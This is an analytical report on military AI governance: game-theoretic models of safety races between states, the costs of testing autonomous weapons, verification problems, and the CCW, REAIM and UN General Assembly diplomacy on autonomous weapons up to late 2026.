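At Minab, an officer would have had to delay the strike to check a newer image of the building. One such delay is a minor disadvantage, but a government that requires careful checks of every target and every new weapon may worry that an enemy who skips them will get ahead.

### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours often become less safe and arm in response, even if nobody wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces to John Herz in 1950.

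Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it favoured building a line after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but he left out the possibility that neither would. In the Department of War memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth similarly called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" without considering whether both sides might slow down.

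### A two-state example

Suppose two rival states are developing the same kind of weapon, and each can either test it carefully or hurry it into service. The numbers below are invented. State A's result comes first in each cell, and higher is better. c stands for the harm a state suffers from accidents if it hurries, such as drones crashing or hitting its own troops.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
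|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| **A hurries** | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 − c for hurrying, so hurrying pays only when c is below 1. If B hurries, A gets 0 for care and 2 − c for hurrying, so hurrying pays when c is below 2. The best choice therefore depends on c:

- **Below 1, hurrying always pays.** At c = 0.5 both states hurry and get 1.5 each, although both would have had 3 if they had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
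- **Between 1 and 2, each state does best by matching the other.** At c = 1.5, care beats hurrying by 3 to 2.5 against a careful rival, but loses by 0 to 0.5 against a hurried one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.
- **Above 2, care always pays.** At c = 2.5, even a state whose rival hurries would get −0.5 by hurrying too, which is worse than 0.

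A credible pledge helps most when c is between 1 and 2, where a state will be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. If state A thinks state B will be careful with probability p, A does better by being careful when p is greater than 2 − c. A therefore has to be more than 90 per cent sure of B when c is 1.1, but only more than 10 per cent sure when c is 1.9. Above 2, neither state needs a pledge. Below 1, a promise alone changes nothing, because a state does better by breaking it even when its rival keeps its word.

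Jervis notes that the prisoner's dilemma becomes easier to escape when the players expect to meet repeatedly. At c = 0.5, a state that breaks a mutual promise gains 0.5 once, then loses 1.5 in every later round, but only if its rival notices and starts hurrying too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found much the same pattern in a model where two companies keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily. The companies race when risk is low, but racing is no longer stable when risk is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

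The value of c differs between systems. A cheap drone that misses its target does its owner little harm, while a false alarm in a nuclear warning system could start a nuclear war, so the same two governments might race to develop AI for drones but hold back on AI for nuclear warning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports an argument that even the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, falls in the middle range of c.

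The accident cost, c, also includes only harm to the state that rushes. If its weapon kills foreign civilians, c may not rise unless the state then loses allies, faces prosecutions or angers its own public. A strong norm could therefore make care worthwhile by raising c.

Real people may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they fell behind. These last two findings come from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the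 players were not making military decisions. Still, they suggest that reassuring a rival may work better than warning it about accidents. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model of states, predicts that when hostility is moderate, the weaker competitor will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

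Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, so a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times its enmity. But the team had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ divided by (n × enmity), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more enmity and rises with μ, because a higher μ means that cutting corners makes less difference to who wins.

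The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2, which means skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's skill** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| **Every team knows everyone's** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

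Knowing rivals' skill usually adds danger because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only unskilled teams cut corners and they are less likely to win against a larger field.

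The model describes a race that ends when one competitor wins, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Armies, by contrast, keep replacing many different systems, and most accidents hurt people nearby rather than the whole world. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include different levels of enmity between competitors, uncertain information and choices made over time.

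*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to states developing a dangerous military technology, and allows for luck. In this version, the race is safer when states know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. One of the paper's examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

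A few historical examples cannot prove the model right. But a small lead rarely decides everything in military AI, so openness about capabilities is probably safer there than Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest.

### What careful rules cost an army

The clearest disadvantage of restraint is delay. Drone makers in Ukraine release new versions within weeks, according to Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. By the time a six-month review approved a drone, Russian jammers might already be able to stop it. Hegseth has applied this reasoning to the Pentagon, saying in a speech that the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His January memorandum makes deployment speed a focus of monthly reports on the Pentagon's leading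 AI projects but mentions no comparable measure of accidents.

The American objection is that a ban restrains only those who obey it. This fits the two-state example, where a careful state facing a hurried one gets 0. But the objection is weaker as an argument against testing than against giving up a weapon, because an army that tests its drones still has them.

The case for care rests on the failures of systems that are not ready. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. In another exercise, boats running software from Anduril had to be towed to shore overnight. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's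 *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

That November, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, one of them after falling 8,000 feet. On the same day, the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract to buy more, according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025). Anduril says such problems are typical of weapons development, which is a fair point, since tests are meant to expose faults. But if a failed test does not delay the next order, the supplier has less reason to fix the fault before selling more drones.

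Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, dev.ua reported. Delivering a weapon early brings no military advantage if soldiers don't trust it enough to use it.

These cases don't prove that stricter rules make an army stronger. Anduril gets a lot of press, successful systems often stay secret, and there is no public comparison of carefully tested weapons with hurried ones.

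Cooperation with allies is another reason for common standards. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes Maven as a flagship part of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. If officers in one country doubt how another tested its software, they may recheck every target it sends and lose the time the software saved. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of it happening. Shared principles may not prevent it, because Mishra and colleagues expect even the United States and Britain to apply similar principles differently.

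Testing probably reduces military advantage less than its critics fear, if it is quick and soldiers' complaints reach the engineers. Ukraine seems to manage both, with short product cycles and users who reject what does not work. Giving up a useful weapon is a bigger sacrifice, and a government will want to know that its rival has given it up too.

### Why limits on software are hard to verify

An inspector can count missile silos, but a software update can change overnight whether a drone needs an operator's approval.

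Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Civilian and military AI look alike, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's other forces. Ferguson also considers reliable verification "nearly impossible" and warns that inspections would invite spying. The technical objection is sound, although he invests in AI companies, which could lose money under strict limits.

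Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware, isolated networks or digital watermarks. Something similar happened with long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed alike in the 1960s. By the 1970s, missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. The two governments made this change for military and engineering reasons, but it also helped outsiders tell missiles from space rockets.

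A watermark would show that software was military, but not how it chose targets, and a state could secretly leave the mark off. Rules about where an army may use a weapon, such as a ban on autonomous attacks in cities, may be somewhat easier to check. Outsiders can usually tell where an attack happened, even when they don't know whether a person chose the target.

In the middle range of the two-state example, verification can be imperfect as long as it makes each side confident enough that the other is being careful. For a weapon whose accident cost is below 1, detecting carelessness helps only if a penalty follows.

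### Rules that cost a rival more

A government can also propose a rule that limits its rival's forces much more than its own. Suppose a state with powerful jammers proposes a ban on drones that attack without a live radio link to an operator. It can present the ban as a defence of human control, and the ban might well save civilians. But the ban would also make enemy drones depend on a link that the state could jam.

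States can protect their own weapons less visibly through definitions and exemptions. China's proposed ban covers only weapons that meet five narrow conditions, the EU's AI Act exempts armed forces, Russia's definition of autonomous weapons excludes ordnance, and the American declaration prohibits no weapons. Technical standards can also favour whoever writes them. Vaynman and Volpe call their proposed group of leading states and companies an "AI cartel", and expect companies to join partly to avoid being excluded from valuable markets. Countries that joined later would have to meet standards that others had written.

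A self-serving proposal may still be sincere. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet could not bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Grey may have fully believed this, though Jervis calls it half right because the British navy could still threaten Germany's colonies and trade.

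An unequal rule can also be worth accepting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and bars the other members from acquiring them. Most countries joined anyway, partly because the treaty gave them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Since motives are hard to establish, other governments do better to look at what the proposer would give up:

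- Does the rule stop it from using something that it already has or is about to buy?
- Would it still want the rule if the two sides' strengths were reversed?
- Will it accept the same inspections that it wants for its rival?
- Does it follow the rule before the others have signed?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. What the state gains by abusing its lead depends partly on the signal it sent earlier. A promise that the state can break without consequence gives the rival very little information, because a state that meant to cheat would make the same promise. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that when a government's words and actions conflict, rivals judge it by its actions, and that even real restraint may do little to change a bad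 reputation.

The state with the jammers could make its proposal more believable by grounding its own drones that attack without a radio link before its rival had to do the same.

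## Why have UN talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

Most proposals to limit autonomous weapons go to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, who have discussed the subject since 2014. In November 2026, they again did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although 163 countries had voted for negotiations three weeks earlier.

### How one country can stop the rest

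The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework convention to which states attach a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. It has five protocols so far, including ones on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Rules on autonomous weapons would form a sixth protocol.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice a decision passes only if no party objects. A single country can therefore block a treaty when the parties adopt an agenda, when they give a group of experts its mandate, when the group agrees its report or when the finished protocol comes up for adoption.

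Some objections concern procedure rather than weapons. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, and that at earlier meetings some states had prevented real debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. Finding someone willing to preside over the 2026 Review Conference, which reviews the whole convention, also seemed hard, though the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually took the job.

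The consensus rule has a sensible purpose. The CCW deals with weapons that armies already own or want, and a major power would probably not join a forum where other countries could outvote it on its own arsenal. The parties have agreed before, as they did on blinding lasers in 1995, but they adopted their last protocol in 2003.

### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the parties decided to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At the 2021 Review Conference, they could not agree on negotiations. In 2023 they told the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations record (2025), but did not say whether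 the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. Automated Decision Research reports that 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. That number passed 70 during one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined them, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation.

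Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the text under discussion that March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way to keep autonomous weapons within the law. The phrase combines the American term, "judgment", with the term treaty supporters prefer, "control". Like both terms, it does not specify how much a person must do.

### The votes in New York

Countries have also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. Resolutions there need only a majority to pass, but they do not create treaty obligations. The full Assembly votes on them again later, and the totals differ slightly.

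| | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 164–5–8 | For | Against | Abstained | None against or abstaining |
| **2024** | 161–3–13 | For | Against | Did not oppose | None against, a handful abstaining |
| **2025** | 156–5–8 | Against | Against | Did not oppose | At most 11 of 27 against or abstaining |
| **2026** | 163–5–9 | Against | Against | Did not oppose | None against, at most nine abstaining |

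A state that "did not oppose" may have voted in favour, abstained or been absent. The five opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

At most 11 of the EU's 27 members voted against or abstained on the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, since only 13 countries did either and two of those were the United States and Russia. Some commentators have wrongly claimed that most EU members did so. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records that Austria tabled the resolution and that Belgium, Ireland and Malta were among its co-sponsors.

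The requests became stronger over the four years. The first resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second led to informal talks in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The third called on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, found this disappointingly modest. The fourth urged them to "advance to negotiations". It still referred to "an instrument" rather than a treaty, so a government that preferred voluntary guidelines could vote for it without contradicting itself.

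### From the September text to the Review Conference

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, and they met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt on the final day that there would be any agreement. The two countries removed or weakened several widely supported provisions, and someone familiar with the session described it to The Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The group agreed on a set of elements only after these changes.

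In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol on the basis of those elements. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft before the end of 2027. Their proposal left the prohibitions to the negotiators. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower version with 15 days of talks each in 2027 and 2028. This would give opponents another year to delay, but it would also give negotiators five more days in total.

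The Review Conference opened on 16 November with an argument over what observers, such as the Red Cross and campaign groups, would be allowed to do (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). Russia blocked the agenda, and negotiators later worked on the mandate in private. A clear majority nevertheless supported Schialer's approach early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline, and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

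The table is based on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the most detailed account of how the wording changed.

| | Wording under discussion | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the conference** | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Schialer, after the seven states had proposed 2027 |
| **Thursday evening** | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | The United States and Russia, apparently |
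| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Unclear |
| **Friday night** | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Treaty supporters, as a concession to Russia and the United States |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Treaty supporters, as a further concession |
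| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "Elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared | Russia, reportedly |

On the last of these changes, the Russian head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This helps to explain why delegates argued until half past three in the morning over "negotiate" and "elaborate", which mean nearly the same thing. A government that agrees to negotiate has accepted that there should be a deal and can expect blame if it prevents one, whereas agreeing to elaborate a text only commits it to keep working on the text.

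Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and had to rely partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. The broad outline of Løvold's account is well supported, because other reports agree on the outcome and on who resisted. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough. It is much less certain which delegation proposed which bracket on Thursday.

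The final decision gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will then recommend whether it should be binding, and the parties will need consensus again to adopt it.

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The new mandate is a slight improvement on the 2023 one, because the experts are now supposed to write the instrument itself and have a date. But nothing in the decision makes opponents more likely to accept the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, said it regretted the outcome.

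### What China, France and Germany did

Løvold, Associated Press and Jurist blame Russia and the United States for weakening the text. None of them says that China helped weaken it or that it defended the word "negotiate". China accepted the outcome, which suits it fairly well because it can still promote its narrow ban when the experts start drafting, and Russia and the United States have taken the blame for the delay.

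France and Germany have moved closer to the treaty supporters since 2017, when they proposed a political declaration that would not have been legally binding. In November 2025 both signed a joint paper, published by the United Nations (2025), that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for the experts' mandate. It repeated the statement by 42 states, which also said they were ready to move towards negotiations inside the CCW. But France and Germany did not join the seven states that proposed a protocol a year later. They were apparently willing to negotiate without leading the campaign for negotiations.

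The EU's members agree on procedure but differ on how hard to push for a treaty. All 27 signed another paper from the United Nations (2025), which opposed attempts to shut out observers. Fifteen signed the paper on the rolling text, and four tabled or co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. By the time of the decisive conference, only Austria, Belgium and Ireland had put their names to the proposal for a protocol. Members that did not sign were not necessarily opposed, and some may simply dislike signing drafts.

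### The case for staying in the CCW

Treaty supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China would probably not join. All three are parties to the CCW, and a CCW protocol is the most likely way to bind any of them. The precedent of landmines is somewhat encouraging. None of the three joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but all three accepted the CCW's amended protocol of 1996, which restricts how armies may use mines and requires them to record where they lay them.

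Treaties made outside the CCW also look less reassuring than they did a few years ago. In den Bosch said in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW reached no agreement. By then, European countries were already leaving the landmine treaty, and Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Russia and Ukraine, which are not parties to the cluster munitions treaty, have both used these weapons in their war, and the United States, also not a party, supplied them to Ukraine.

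Autonomous weapons may be harder to ban in this way than mines were. Most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but many now believe they need autonomy to counter jamming. Limits on software are also harder to verify.

### The case for a treaty made elsewhere

The CCW's handling of cluster munitions gives reason to doubt that it will do better in 2028. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which don't explode at first and kill civilians later. In October 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked a CCW Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on them (Human Rights Watch, *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*). Four of those six were also among the seven that proposed an autonomous weapons protocol in 2026. The 2006 conference refused the request and also failed to agree on a protocol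 on anti-vehicle mines after five years of work (United Nations, *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting*, 2008).

Norway then invited willing countries to negotiate outside the CCW. They finished a treaty on cluster munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, about 18 months after the CCW rejected the idea. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Final Document* (2008) lists 107 participating states. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation in October 1996 to the signing ceremony.

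The CCW kept negotiating its own, weaker protocol on cluster munitions until 2011, with American support. Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed a stricter alternative, the United Nations' *Draft Alternative Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011). That year's Review Conference adopted neither. Dozens of countries had objected that the weaker protocol would make weapons they had already banned acceptable again. The veto can therefore also help treaty supporters once they have their own treaty to defend.

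Treaties of this kind sometimes affect countries that never join. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for more than two decades after 1997, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing low orders and the political climate. Neither example proves that a treaty was the cause, since American forces had other weapons and fought mostly in wars where mines were of little use to them. But the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have not produced even a stigma that makes these weapons harder to sell.

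A third possibility is to negotiate at the UN and let the General Assembly vote on the result. Governments did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. China abstained and joined the treaty seven years later. This route would keep the major powers in the negotiations without giving any of them a veto, and it would include countries that do not belong to the CCW. Løvold counts 130 supporters of a new treaty, more than the CCW has members, so at least a few of them have no say in the Geneva talks.

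Supporters can pursue a treaty outside the CCW while still taking part in its talks. The countries that made the cluster munitions treaty went on attending the CCW, and a group could start drafting a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2027 while the CCW's experts meet. If the CCW produced a binding protocol by 2028, the outside draft would become a stronger second option, and if it did not, supporters would have lost less time than if they had waited. Russia and the United States might also be more willing to compromise if they knew that others would go ahead without them, although that did not happen with landmines or cluster munitions.

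The larger risk is that few countries with modern armies would join. Many of the 163 countries that voted for negotiations do not build autonomous weapons and would give up nothing by banning them. Support from France, Germany, South Korea and Turkey would matter more, much as British and French support did for the landmine treaty. Without such countries, a treaty would reflect a widely held view but change very little about what armies buy.

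### A majority that could not make law

The votes suggest that most governments share at least a general norm that the world should agree on rules for autonomous weapons. Support for these resolutions has always been well above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of states.

The size of the majority depends on the question, however. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the Review Conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is fewer than the 163 in the General Assembly, but the CCW has fewer members. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three-quarters of its membership, a share not far below the General Assembly's. Only around a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. So states broadly agree that binding rules would be acceptable, but far fewer consider them urgent.

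American influence looks surprisingly small in these figures. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, when support fell by only five countries. Support rose by seven countries in 2026, even though that year's text contained stronger demands. The comparison is rough because the resolutions differed from year to year. But if other governments took their idea of normal conduct from the United States, more of them should have followed when it changed its vote.

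The same isolation made hardly any difference in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Russia only had to keep rejecting a verb until the other governments tired and dropped it, which took a veto rather than normative power. The United States used the same rule to win a weaker text from governments that had mostly voted the other way in October.

Any normative power shown in this episode belongs mainly to smaller countries. Austria tabled the 2025 resolution, Brazil spoke for the 42 states that were ready to negotiate, and African governments brought that number above 70. They have changed what most governments say about autonomous weapons, so much that only five were willing to vote against negotiations. Only a treaty open for signature would show whether most governments would accept binding rules that the major powers refuse.

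## What have the powers agreed about military AI outside the treaty talks?

While the Geneva talks went on, governments made promises about military AI at international summits, in UN General Assembly resolutions and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. None of these promises is legally binding, but they cover more than autonomous weapons, including the targeting software that armies already use and the systems that control nuclear weapons.

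### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023. Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups attend the summits, and governments can endorse a non-binding document at the end. The endorsement figures below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. For the latest summit, they come from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

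| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| **Endorsing states** | More than 50 | More than 60 | 45 |
| **United States** | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **China** | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| **Russia** | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

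The Seoul document listed 20 actions but did little to explain how to carry them out, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026) is more practical. Under it, armies would test each AI system for defined uses, review the legality of new weapons, keep records that investigators could follow later, and name an official in charge of responsible AI. Software that recommends decisions should support human judgement, not replace it. The United States attacked Iran 23 days after the summit ended. An army that kept the records the document describes could answer most of the open questions about the Minab school, at least in private.

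Many of the commitments are optional. Governments should "consider" risk assessments, share information "where consistent with national security" and explore visits to one another's facilities "where feasible". There are no deadlines or inspectors. An outsider could find out whether a government has published a policy or named an official, but not whether it tested a system properly.

The document also leaves out three recommendations from the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch government set up. As RSIS points out, the commission called for a binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts.

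Earlier objections only partly explain why the United States and China stayed out in 2026. An American diplomat had told a UN committee in November 2025 that the United States welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN, and the country had helped to lead the first two REAIM summits, which are outside the UN. A change of policy at home seems a better explanation for the American decision. Less than a month before the 2026 summit, Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" of AI models, which is hard to reconcile with testing each system for defined uses.

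China had refused the Seoul document mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. But the A Coruña document does not mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps Beijing saw no reason to accept limits that Washington had rejected, or preferred to discuss them at the UN.

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the document on the day. Delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than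 their adversaries do.

American influence looks greater here than in the votes on autonomous weapons, where support hardly fell when the United States changed sides. But the A Coruña document was also more specific than the earlier ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in support for it was due to the United States.

### Two resolutions at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI, the subject of the summits, to the UN General Assembly in 2024. On 6 November 2025, the First Committee approved their second resolution on it and a new one from Mexico on AI in nuclear command. The table combines the committee votes that Klare reported with the final votes of 1 December from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The source for China's abstention is RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

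| | AI in the military domain | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee (for, against, abstaining)** | 166–5–5 | 115–8–44 |
| **Full Assembly** | 167–5–5 | 118–9–44 |
| **United States** | Against | Against |
| **Russia** | Against | Against |
| **China** | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained |
| **EU members** | None against or abstaining | Only France against |

The main addition in the Dutch and South Korean resolution was a plan for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The American delegate still objected, saying the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI, citing its policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for military AI. About two months later,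 Hegseth redefined responsible AI and listed testing among the Pentagon's "blockers".

Russia said the resolution promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks. It also suggested that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. The UN's estimates for the Geneva meeting total only $77,600, so money was probably not the main issue.

Some supporters shared parts of these objections. Mexico voted in favour but complained that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" use meant before UN members could agree on it. India, another supporter, rejected obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, as did the United States and Russia. Russia's complaint that a few states are defining responsible use for everyone else therefore has more support than the vote suggests.

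The United States did not attend the Geneva discussion of 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and most participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. The Dutch and South Korean resolution has since passed for a third year, according to South Korea's official website (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026).

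#### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Mexico's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), members went further and demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not independently start a decision to use these weapons. Outsiders could check whether a state had published a policy, but not whether its machines worked as the policy described.

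No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. RSIS attributes such reluctance to these states' dislike of any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But the resolution takes note of earlier statements on human control by four of them, one from China and the United States and another from France and Britain. It does not mention a similar statement from Russia.

Part of the explanation may be that the resolution covers more than China and the United States had promised. They had affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The resolution also covers command and communications systems, which include much of the equipment that detects an attack and carries orders. If an AI system had raised the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and a Soviet leader had believed it and ordered a launch, that would not have broken the American and Chinese promise, because a person would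 have made the decision. The resolution calls for human oversight of the software that raised the alarm as well.

### What the United States and China promised each other

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, two months after China had refused similar wording in Seoul. China may have found the wording easier to accept as one of two equals than as one of more than 60 signatories. Both governments probably gave up little, since neither is known to want a machine to make this decision. The promise is also nearly impossible to verify, because few military systems are more secret than those that control nuclear weapons.

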